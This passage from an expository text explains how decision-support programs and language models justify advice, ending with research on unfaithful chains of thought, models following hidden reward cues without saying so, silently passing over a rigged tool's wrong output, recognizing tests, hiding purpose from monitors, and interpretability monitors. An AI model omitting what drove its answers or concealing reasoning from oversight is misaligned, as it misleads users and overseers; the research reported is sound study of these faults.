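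1. Find what makes the expected utilities differ. One option may have a branch that the other lacks, such as a surgical complication, or matching branches may have different probabilities or utilities.
2. Choose a way of explaining the most important differences, and build a symbolic expression that justifies the choice.
3. Turn the expression into English.

In the treat-or-wait case, both options have the same two branches with the same probabilities, so the utilities must account for the difference. Treatment is much better than waiting if the patient has Hodgkin's disease (0.90 against 0.40) and slightly worse if she has mononucleosis (0.95 against 1.00). A program of this kind might write:

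"Treating now is slightly better than waiting. Mononucleosis is much more likely than Hodgkin's disease, and treating it would do some harm. But waiting would do far more harm if the patient has Hodgkin's, and this outweighs the difference in likelihood."

Every statement in that paragraph is true, but the decision depends entirely on "outweighs", which the patient has to take on trust. Waiting when the patient has Hodgkin's does ten times as much harm as needless treatment, and mononucleosis is nine times as likely as Hodgkin's, so treatment is better. If the probability of Hodgkin's were 0.08 instead of 0.1, mononucleosis would be 11.5 times as likely and waiting would be better. The program would then produce nearly the same paragraph with the opposite conclusion.

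Advice can be explained without numbers when one option is at least as good as the others in every branch. If treatment did no harm to patients with mononucleosis, "it helps if you have Hodgkin's and does no harm if you don't" would be a complete argument. When the best option differs between branches, the explanation needs at least one number. The most useful one here is probably the threshold, as in "Waiting would be better if the chance of Hodgkin's were below about one in eleven."

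Langlotz and colleagues suggest that clinicians may find such explanations "more persuasive and acceptable" than those from decision analysis or symbolic methods alone. Persuasiveness is useful when the advice is right, but if the pathologist has overestimated the chance of Hodgkin's, a persuasive explanation makes the error harder to catch.

### Trade-offs between objectives

Some decisions involve little uncertainty but several objectives. The computer scientist David Klein (1987), in *Explaining and Refining Decision-Theoretic Choices*, gives the example of a computer operator whose machine is about to run out of queue space because a huge file is waiting for a broken printer. The operator could print it on a fast printer that uses only expensive paper, or copy it to tape and print it later, which would mean more work and a longer wait for the user. An additive value model scores each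 option on each objective, multiplies the scores by weights, and adds up the results. With invented numbers:

| Objective | Weight | Fast printer | Tape | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short wait for the user | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | +0.40 |
| Cheap paper | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.24 |
| Little work for the operator | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | +0.10 |
| Total | | 0.71 | 0.45 | +0.26 |

The last column contains everything needed to compare the two options. In Klein and Shortliffe's 1994 framework, a program mentions the objectives whose weighted differences stand out from the rest. It might recommend that the operator use the fast printer, mainly because the user will get the file sooner, although the paper costs more.

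Klein also wanted people to be able to repair the model when its justification didn't convince them. An operator who cares more about paper can raise its weight. If the other two weights keep their proportions, tape becomes the better choice once the weight on paper passes 0.47. If the program reports this figure, the operator can disagree about one weight without rejecting the whole recommendation.

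The weights are easy to misread, however. A weight of 0.3 for paper measures the importance of going from the most expensive paper on the scale to the cheapest. It doesn't mean that paper accounts for 30 percent of what matters to the operator in general. If somebody widens the scale to include paper that costs twice as much, the weight has to change, even though the operator's preferences have not. An explanation such as "Paper matters less to you than waiting time" can therefore be false even when 0.3 is the right weight.

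Khaled Belahcène and colleagues (2017) explain a choice without discussing weights, as a series of swaps that each involve only a few objectives. Here the first swap would be a shorter wait in exchange for more expensive paper, and the second would be less work with nothing given up. The operator can accept or reject each swap on its own. Qiaoting Zhong and colleagues (2019) translate a simpler decision model, based on how many goals each option achieves, into arguments and counterarguments, and generate explanations from the resulting disputes. Legal practitioners who used this method to look for similar past cases found the explanations helpful.

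Researchers also fit additive models to data, and inspecting the terms can reveal mistakes. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) trained one to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, where they did well. Doctors who saw the asthma term could recognize that treating these patients as low-risk would be dangerous, and correct the term.

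### Plus and minus signs

An explanation can also leave out the size of every effect and give only its direction. Michael Wellman's qualitative probabilistic networks (1988) do this for probabilities. One variable has a positive influence on another if making the first true never lowers the probability of the second, whatever the values of the second's other causes. Two rules combine these signs:

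- Along a chain, multiply them. A plus followed by a minus gives a minus, and two minuses give a plus.
- Where separate routes lead to the same variable, add them. Two pluses give a plus, but a plus and a minus give a question mark.

Henrion and Druzdzel used signs in their explanation program, QIQ, because people in their sneezing study had reasoned from one event to the next in a similar way. They needed a further rule for two causes of the same effect. If a and b are independent possible causes of an effect c, and c has happened, then learning that a is true makes b less likely when

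P(c | a and b) × P(c | neither) < P(c | only a) × P(c | only b)

Harry sneezes with probability 0.99 if he has both a cold and an allergy, 0.9 if he has only one of them, and 0 if he has neither. Because 0.99 × 0 is less than 0.9 × 0.9, once he has sneezed, evidence for one cause makes the other less likely. The inequality is reversed in a case where smoke appears with probability 0.9 when there is both flammable material and a spark, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Because 0.9 × 0.1 is more than 0.1 × 0.1, someone who sees smoke and finds flammable material should become more confident that there was a spark.

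With these rules, QIQ can retrace the chain from the barking to Harry's cold. Barking makes a dog more likely (plus), a dog makes a cat less likely (minus), a cat makes an allergy more likely (plus), and an allergy makes a cold less likely (minus). The two minuses cancel, so the barking makes a cold more likely.

The method as Henrion and Druzdzel describe it covers only true-or-false variables in networks with at most one route between any two of them, and many medical problems don't fit. For example, treatment affects a patient's welfare both through the cancer it may cure and through its side effects. The first effect is positive and the second negative, so the sign of their sum is unknown. Signs alone, like words without quantities, can't show which effect is larger, so they can't settle whether to treat or wait.

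QIQ's other method of explanation compares scenarios and does use numbers. Asked why Harry probably has a cold after he sneezes, it produces roughly this:

| Scenario | Probability |
|---|---|
| Cold, no cat | 0.47 |
| Other scenarios with a cold | 0.06 |
| No cold, and a cat causing an allergy | 0.48 |

QIQ then compares the two main scenarios by the events that differ between them. A cold is much less likely than no cold, which favours the cat scenario, but a cat is also much less likely than no cat, which favours the cold scenario. To keep the text short, QIQ ignores any contrast smaller than a factor of 1.2 and groups scenarios that contribute less than 15 percent of the probability on their side.

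In this case the shortcut hides the reason for the answer. QIQ calculates that a cold is slightly more likely than not, at 0.52, even though its main cold scenario is slightly less likely than the rival scenario. The conclusion depends on the "other" scenarios, which the user learns nothing about. Henrion and Druzdzel also mention a more serious danger, that an unlikely scenario may matter most if it ends in death. A program that dropped every diagnosis below 15 percent would leave out Hodgkin's disease, the only reason to treat the patient.

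### Rules that people can run by hand

Occasionally the best procedure is simple enough to need no translation. Henrion and colleagues describe a study of motorcycle repair in which mechanics could find a fault at the lowest average cost by always testing next the part with the lowest ratio of testing cost to probability of failure. Suppose one part takes ten minutes to test and is at fault half the time, and another takes two minutes and is at fault a fifth of the time. The ratios are 20 and 10, so the mechanic should start with the second part. In simulations that used the mechanics' own estimates of costs and probabilities, this rule did about 20 percent better than the order the mechanics suggested.

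More often, a simple rule gives up some accuracy in principle. Robyn Dawes (1979) showed how little it may lose in practice. To predict students' grades, for example, he put each piece of information on a common scale, made sure that higher always meant better, and added up the scores with equal weights. Here are three of his comparisons, where 1 would be a perfect correlation with the outcome:

| Prediction | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
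|---|---|---|---|
| Grades of Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

Weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance patterns in it, and equal weights avoid that error. Equal weights did worse in the psychiatric case, where the fitted weights held up well on new patients. Someone also has to choose the right information and know whether higher or lower values are better. Dawes thought experts are good at this but bad at combining the information.

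Other rules don't add anything up. "Take the best" compares two options on the most reliable cue and stops if they differ, going on to the next cue only if they don't. Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein (1999) tried it on 20 problems, such as which of two high schools has the higher dropout rate:

| Rule | Cues used, on average | Correct on the data used to fit it | Correct on new data |
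|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Equal weights | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Paula Parpart and colleagues (2018) proved that both simple rules are limiting cases of Bayesian inference with extremely strong prior assumptions. In all their simulations, models between those extremes and ordinary regression predicted best. These models used the weaker information but limited its influence, which worked better than ignoring it. The advantage of the simple rules is that people can apply them without a computer, though they will make a few more errors.

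A fast-and-frugal tree does the same for sorting cases into two groups. The user answers one question at a time, and at least one answer to each question leads straight to a decision. Doctors in a Michigan hospital had been sending about 90 percent of patients with severe chest pain to the coronary care unit, so Lee Green and David Mehr (1997) gave them a tree for deciding who should go there. A patient with a particular change in the electrocardiogram goes to the unit. Otherwise, a patient whose main complaint isn't chest pain gets an ordinary bed. Of the rest, those with at least one of several other warning signs go to the unit. The tree detected more of the heart attacks than the doctors had, and sent fewer other patients to the unit.

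A doctor can run such a tree from memory, and a patient can see exactly which answer determined where she was sent. It is harder to see why the tree has the shape it does. Its designer decides how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed heart attack, then builds that decision into the order of the questions and the choice of which answers end in "coronary care". A patient who dreads needless treatment more than the designer expected needs a different tree, because this one has no setting she can change.

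Falk Lieder and colleagues use computers to discover rules of this sort. Their programs first work out a nearly optimal strategy, including which information is worth looking up, and then search for a short description that reproduces most of it. Julian Skirzyński, Frederic Becker and Lieder (2021) found that people planned better when they received these strategies as flowcharts. But the flowcharts were tedious to follow, so the group began turning them into step-by-step instructions in plain English. Becker and colleagues (2022) found that these instructions improved people's choices of mortgages and of routes for a road trip. The instructions don't explain why the steps work, so they give little guidance to people whose circumstances differ from those assumed in the calculation.

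### How much an explanation can leave out

An explanation can be incomplete without being misleading. Weld and Bansal's criterion is that someone who believes an explanation should be able to predict what would change the advice. The paragraph about treating and waiting fails this test because a reader can't tell from it that lowering the utility of needless treatment from 0.95 to 0.94 would reverse the recommendation.

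Other explanations fail by suggesting something false. A popular method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017 divides any prediction into contributions from each piece of information, using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. This works well for an additive model. But suppose a program gives a score of 1 to patients who have two findings together and 0 to everyone else. When a patient with both findings is compared with one who has neither, the method assigns each finding a contribution of 0.5. A doctor would naturally infer that removing one finding would halve the score, but the score would fall to 0.

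Horvitz's *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* treats how much detail to give as a decision. The value of a program's answer to a physician may depend on its speed, accuracy and clarity of explanation, and the answer is less valuable if the doctor can't follow the reasoning, just as it is if it comes late. Horvitz worked with physicians in intensive care and tissue pathology to measure how they traded these qualities against each other. In an emergency, a rough answer now can be more useful than an exact one in ten minutes, and the same is presumably true of explanations.

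This gives designers a principled way to choose between a one-line reason and a full table, but it adds utilities that the user never sees. If a designer gives clarity too much weight, the program will select a neat explanation over an accurate one, and a doctor who reads only the explanation won't know that the program gave up accuracy for clarity.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

Henrion and Druzdzel reported early signs that QIQ's explanations improved users' insight, and called for larger comparisons. Most large studies since then have tested explanations of machine-learning predictions instead of expected-utility advice, but the questions are much the same.

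Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had 3,800 people estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, showing some people the model's weights and others only its answers. Those who saw the weights of a model with two features were better at predicting its estimates, but no better at following the model when it was right. Seeing the weights also made people worse at noticing large errors about unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information to look at. People who can predict a model's output therefore can't necessarily tell when to dispute it.

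In experiments by Gagan Bansal, Weld and colleagues (2021), people judged the tone of product reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their answers, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

The same concern arises in medicine. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure, sometimes with predictions from an AI and heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. Without help they were right 73 percent of the time. The changes from that figure were:

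| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased AI | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps for the biased AI often highlighted parts of the image that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which should have been a warning. Showing the clinicians these maps recovered only about two of the eleven points they had lost, and that difference could have been due to chance.

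Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) reduced over-reliance on advice by making people think before they accepted it, for instance by asking for their own answer first. People liked these designs least, so a designer who goes by users' ratings may choose a less effective design.

Explanations help in some conditions. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes to solve with an AI that sometimes suggested the wrong exit. Explanations reduced reliance on bad advice when a maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the answer easy to check. When checking the explanation took about as much work as solving the maze, people tended to accept the advice anyway.

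Anyone with the four utilities can confirm the patient's threshold of 1/11 in a minute. To check the pathologist's probability of 0.1, the patient would have to examine the evidence behind it or ask a second pathologist.

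## Language models that state their confidence and reasons

A patient can also ask a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. The model might write, "This is unlikely to be Hodgkin's disease, but I would start treatment, because a delay could be dangerous." This sounds more like a doctor than Pathfinder's bar charts did, but Pathfinder's explanations came from the same probabilities as its recommendations. A language model calculates with billions of numbers, none of them labelled as the chance of Hodgkin's, and it generates "unlikely" and "because" the same way it generates every other word. The patient therefore needs to know how often the disease is present when the model writes that it is unlikely, and whether the danger of delay affected the recommendation.

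### What a model means by "likely"

Catarina Belem and colleagues (2024) gave ten language models sentences in which someone expressed uncertainty about a statement, and asked what probability the speaker had in mind. Seven of the models gave numbers much like people's. But whether the statement was true affected the models' numbers more than people's. If Ann says it is unlikely that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a model should give her "unlikely" the same number as if she had said it about Sydney. A model that gives a higher number for Canberra has let its own information affect how it interprets her words.

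Zhisheng Tang, Ke Shen and Mayank Kejriwal (2026) found that models and people agree on extreme phrases such as "impossible" but agree less on hedges such as "maybe". Kejriwal gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for 80 percent while its reader takes the word to mean about 65 percent.

A model that interprets such phrases correctly may still misuse them when describing its own answers. In *MetaFaith* (2025), Gabrielle Liu and colleagues compared how decisive a model's answers sounded with how often it gave the same answer when asked again. The match was generally poor, but it improved considerably when the models were told to reflect on their uncertainty.

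### Calibration

A model's stated confidence is calibrated if 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right, and likewise for every other confidence level. Long Phan and colleagues (2025) tested this with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. GPT-4o got about 3 percent of them right, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by almost 90 percentage points. GPT-5, released later that year, got about a quarter right, and the difference was about 50 points. These figures exaggerate the problem because the researchers had kept only questions that earlier models got wrong. Even a model that was calibrated across all questions would look overconfident on questions chosen because it got them wrong.

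Adam Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame much of the overconfidence on how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.1, which beats admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence threshold t in the question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. If t is 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points, and answering has an expected score of

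p − 3 × (1 − p) = 4p − 3

where p is the chance of being right. This is above zero only if p is above 0.75. It is the same kind of calculation that gave the patient her threshold of 1/11.

Developers can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Mehul Damani and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give each answer with a confidence q. It earned 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty of (1 − q)² if the answer was right and q² if it was wrong. If the chance of being right is p, the average reward is

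p − p × (1 − q)² − (1 − p) × q²

This is highest when q equals p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting its actual chance of being correct. On questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 37 percentage points to 3, with hardly any loss of accuracy. The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar kinds of questions, so a model calibrated on trivia might not be calibrated on questions about lymph nodes.

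Calibration alone wouldn't make a model's confidence useful to a doctor. A model that is right 70 percent of the time and gives 70 percent as its confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the doctor can't tell from that number which answers to doubt.

### Longer explanations, more trust

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers, Padhraic Smyth and colleagues measured both properties in models and users. They showed people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, with the models' explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared people's confidence with the model's internal confidence, which for multiple-choice questions was the probability the model assigned to the option it chose.

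People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right, and the models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than these readers did. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when they were no more accurate. This mistake is understandable, because a person who can talk at length about a subject has usually studied it, whereas a language model can write at length about any subject.

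Steyvers and colleagues then changed the wording to match the internal confidence, so that a doubtful answer opened with a phrase like "I am not sure". Both gaps narrowed, so the models had contained useful information about their own reliability that their ordinary explanations left out. But the researchers chose the new wording themselves, using probabilities that ordinary chatbot users don't see. Unless a developer makes a similar change, the patient has only the wording the model produces.

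### Hiding a cue

An explanation is faithful if it names what produced the answer. Researchers can test this without understanding how a model works internally. They ask a question, ask it again with a cue that points to a particular answer, and pick out the cases where the model switches to that answer. In those cases the cue very probably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

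Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, mention the cues they use. The six kinds of cue included a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cues it had used 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. The chains of thought that left out the cue were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models had not omitted it to save space. When the researchers trained models on tasks that rewarded following a cue to a wrong answer, the models learned to follow it almost every time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

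Newer models can behave the same way. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100. It always gave an odd number. When they added a line of code to its instructions showing that even numbers earned a reward, it almost always gave an even number, and it never mentioned the reward. The result depended on the exact wording of the prompt, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

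In another of their tests, a user asked Opus 4.6 to work out a sum with a calculator tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, so a user would have concluded that the tool worked and had confirmed the answer, and might have relied on the tool for the next sum.

Models' explanations of their medical answers have similar faults. Katie Matton and colleagues (2025) edited individual facts in medical questions to see which ones changed a model's answer, and found cases where the model's explanation cited evidence that had not affected the answer. In those cases, a doctor who disputed the cited evidence would not be addressing the basis for the answer.

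People also leave out influences when they explain their choices, as when they name one reason for picking a gamble but respond to several. A model's explanations are easier to check than a doctor's, because a researcher can ask the model the same question again with the patient's age removed but can't make the doctor forget the age she has already heard.

The cue experiments also have a limit, because a model can copy a professor's answer without reasoning and so doesn't need to write anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks that were too hard to do without writing out the steps, and the models struggled to keep their purpose out of the text. On that evidence, written reasoning is most informative about the hardest problems. But models can solve a growing set of problems without writing. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude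 Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Turning internal activity into text

Researchers therefore also look for a model's reasons in its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between reading a text and writing the next word. The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built, a natural language autoencoder, consists of two language models. One turns an activation into a written description. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The researchers train them together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, and score them by

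1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the descriptions were no help, and a score of 1 means they allowed perfect reconstruction. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions could score well without being true or even readable. For example, the two models could in principle have developed a private code. The researchers tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes reduced the score only slightly, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

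In the odd-number test, the descriptions included the reward for even numbers, although the model's answer did not. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations while it processed the instructions. The model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. This is better evidence than a plausible description alone because it connects the description's content to the model's behavior.

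Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a search for signs that Claude was treating a situation as a test without mentioning it. The tool's descriptions contained such signs in 16 percent of runs of a test for destructive actions during coding and on 26 percent of the problems in a standard programming benchmark, compared with under 1 percent of real conversations. In another exercise, an automated investigator tried to find a motive that researchers had trained into a small model. It succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with the tool and less than 3 percent of the time without it.

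The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned a chronicle that was not in the text. Claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about specifics, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring words were more often true than isolated ones. These errors are easy to catch by reading the original text, but there is no original to check a claim about the model's reasoning against. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) suggests that some invented details come from the describing model's predictions about what text usually contains. If so, a description may sound like a sensible medical argument because medical arguments usually sound that way.

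A reader would want to know how much to trust each description. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways of adding a measure of confidence to a related tool, whose descriptions come without one. The tool had to recover a secret word hidden in another model. The best method was to list the possible words in advance and have the tool score each one. This could suit a diagnosis, where a doctor can list the candidates, better than a search for a reason nobody has thought of.

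According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain a model's mechanisms completely, and some of the company's monitors now rely on tools that translate activations into text. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. When a model advises a patient, the tools could reveal that the model was responding to something it didn't mention, such as a drug advertisement, but they can't yet confirm that its stated reasons are real and complete.

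### Fitting a utility function to a model

Economists infer people's utilities from their choices, and Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) did the same with language models in *Utility Engineering*. They described 500 possible events, asked models which of two they would prefer, and repeated each question with the options in both orders. They then gave each event an average utility μ and a variance σ², and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B is

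Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ is the same function as in the noise model of risky choice. The utilities fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Circular preferences became rare in the largest models. The researchers also included lotteries between events, and the utilities that larger models gave to lotteries were closer to the probability-weighted averages of the prizes.

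Some inferred values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) objected that the method forced the model to choose. They found that GPT-4o mostly treated lives in different countries as equal when that was an option. They also showed that small changes in format can shift models' answers to questions about values.

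The objection also comes up in experiments on people, who contradict themselves more often when forced to choose between options they can't compare. The method also has trouble distinguishing indifference from confusion. If a model always picks the option listed first, averaging the two orders gives 50 percent, which is recorded as indifference. Neither problem explains why larger models' choices fit so much better, since random or confused answers would not produce an orderly ranking of 500 events.

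But a good fit shows only that the model chooses as if it had these utilities. Researchers would first have to check whether the utilities predict the model's advice to a patient in situations unlike the ones used to measure them before concluding that they guide that advice. Mazeika and colleagues took a step in this direction by asking open-ended questions, and the largest models usually named the outcome that had the highest utility based on their earlier choices.

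### Making a model write out the calculation

Instead of inferring a model's probabilities and utilities, a designer can make the model state them before it gives advice. Ollie Liu and colleagues (2025) built a system called DeLLMa that does this in four steps:

1. The model lists the unknown factors that matter to the decision, and the values each could take.
2. It rates each value with a phrase such as "likely" or "very unlikely", and the system converts the phrases into probabilities.
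3. The system draws possible situations from these probabilities, pairs them with actions, and has the model say which pairs it prefers. It fits utilities to the answers.
4. Ordinary code averages the utilities for each action and picks the highest.

The researchers tested DeLLMa on choosing which crop to plant and which stock to buy, where they could look up which choice had turned out best. DeLLMa was up to 40 percent more accurate than other ways of prompting the same models.

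A user can read the factors, change "likely" to "unlikely", and see whether the advice changes. The last step is also faithful by construction, because the code really does choose by the numbers it displays. The weak point is the third step, since comparisons between outcomes supply mainly an order. Take the patient's four outcomes. From best to worst, they are waiting with mononucleosis, treatment with mononucleosis, treatment with Hodgkin's, and waiting with Hodgkin's. If a model always ranks them this way, a system that knows only the ranking might space them evenly, as 3, 2, 1 and 0:

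treat now: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9

wait: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7

It would advise her to wait, although her own utilities favour treatment. The ranking is right, but the distances between the utilities are wrong. A system like DeLLMa could measure those distances by asking about gambles like Nathwani's magic pill.

Later systems also make the calculation visible. Xiusi Chen and colleagues (2025) describe DecisionFlow, in which the model lists the actions, their attributes and any constraints, then builds a utility function from them. DecisionFlow was up to 30 percent more accurate than strong prompting methods on two sets of high-stakes problems.

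All these systems need to get the utilities from the user, not the model. Linlu Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could learn a user's tastes from a series of flight choices. The models improved little after the first choice until the researchers trained them to imitate a program that used Bayes' rule. Ryan Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict people's choices from Peterson's large collection of gambles, and the predictions were closer to expected value than the actual choices were. If a model assumes that a patient who refuses a small risk is maximizing expected utility, it will infer that she strongly dislikes the outcome, when she may just be giving a small probability too much weight.

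### MAI-DxO

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a diagnostic system that combines language models with a deliberate procedure for gathering evidence. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the latest results in October, alongside a paper in *Science*. Like Pathfinder, the system chooses what to find out next, but it can ask any question and order any test instead of choosing from a fixed list of tissue features.

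Harsha Nori and colleagues set out the design in a 2025 paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. Each begins with a short summary, and a second program reveals further findings only on request. MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors:

- The first keeps a ranked list of the most likely diagnoses, with probabilities.
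- The second proposes tests that would best separate them.
- The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.
- The fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little.
- The fifth checks the others' work for errors.

After each discussion, the panel asks a question, orders a test or commits to a diagnosis.

King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that this early version diagnosed up to 85 percent of the cases correctly, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians, who worked without colleagues, textbooks or search engines. In the new study, as described by Park (2026) in the Korean report *MS Unveils Medical Diagnostic Tool MAI-DxO*, the system scored 83 percent on the journal cases, compared with 36 percent for generalists with textbooks and internet search and 22 percent for generalists without them. On cases from American emergency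 admissions, the system scored 80 percent and doctors scored 47 percent.

The comparison still favors the system, because specialists or whole teams normally handle cases as hard as the journal's, and neither took part. The gap was smaller but still large on the emergency cases, which are closer to a generalist's ordinary work. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation could not show whether patients would do better. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

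It is also unclear how much of the accuracy comes from the panel. Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian report *Microsoft Says Its AI Outperforms Doctors in Complex Cases*, says that, according to the study's own data, much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and the panel added to it. The best results came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 model was right 79 percent of the time on its own and 80 percent with the panel, but the panel cut the cost of testing by about 70 percent. Much of the panel's value in that version came from deciding which tests not to order.

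A physician can read the whole consultation, including every question and test, the cost of each test, the list of diagnoses and the objections to them. A single answer from a chatbot provides less, and a doctor who thinks the panel overlooked a cheap blood test can point to where it should have ordered one. But she can't tell whether the discussion produced the diagnosis. One model writes all five parts, so their agreement isn't that of five independent doctors. The model may also have seen some of the published cases in training and recognized the answer, in which case the debate would read like diagnosis without contributing to it. She could check a particular reason by running the case again without the finding that the panel called decisive, and if the ranking stays the same, that finding wasn't decisive.

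To advise the patient, she would also need the probability of Hodgkin's, because the choice between treating and waiting depends on it even when mononucleosis is more likely. The accuracy figures count only correct final diagnoses, so researchers would have to test separately whether the panel's probabilities are calibrated.
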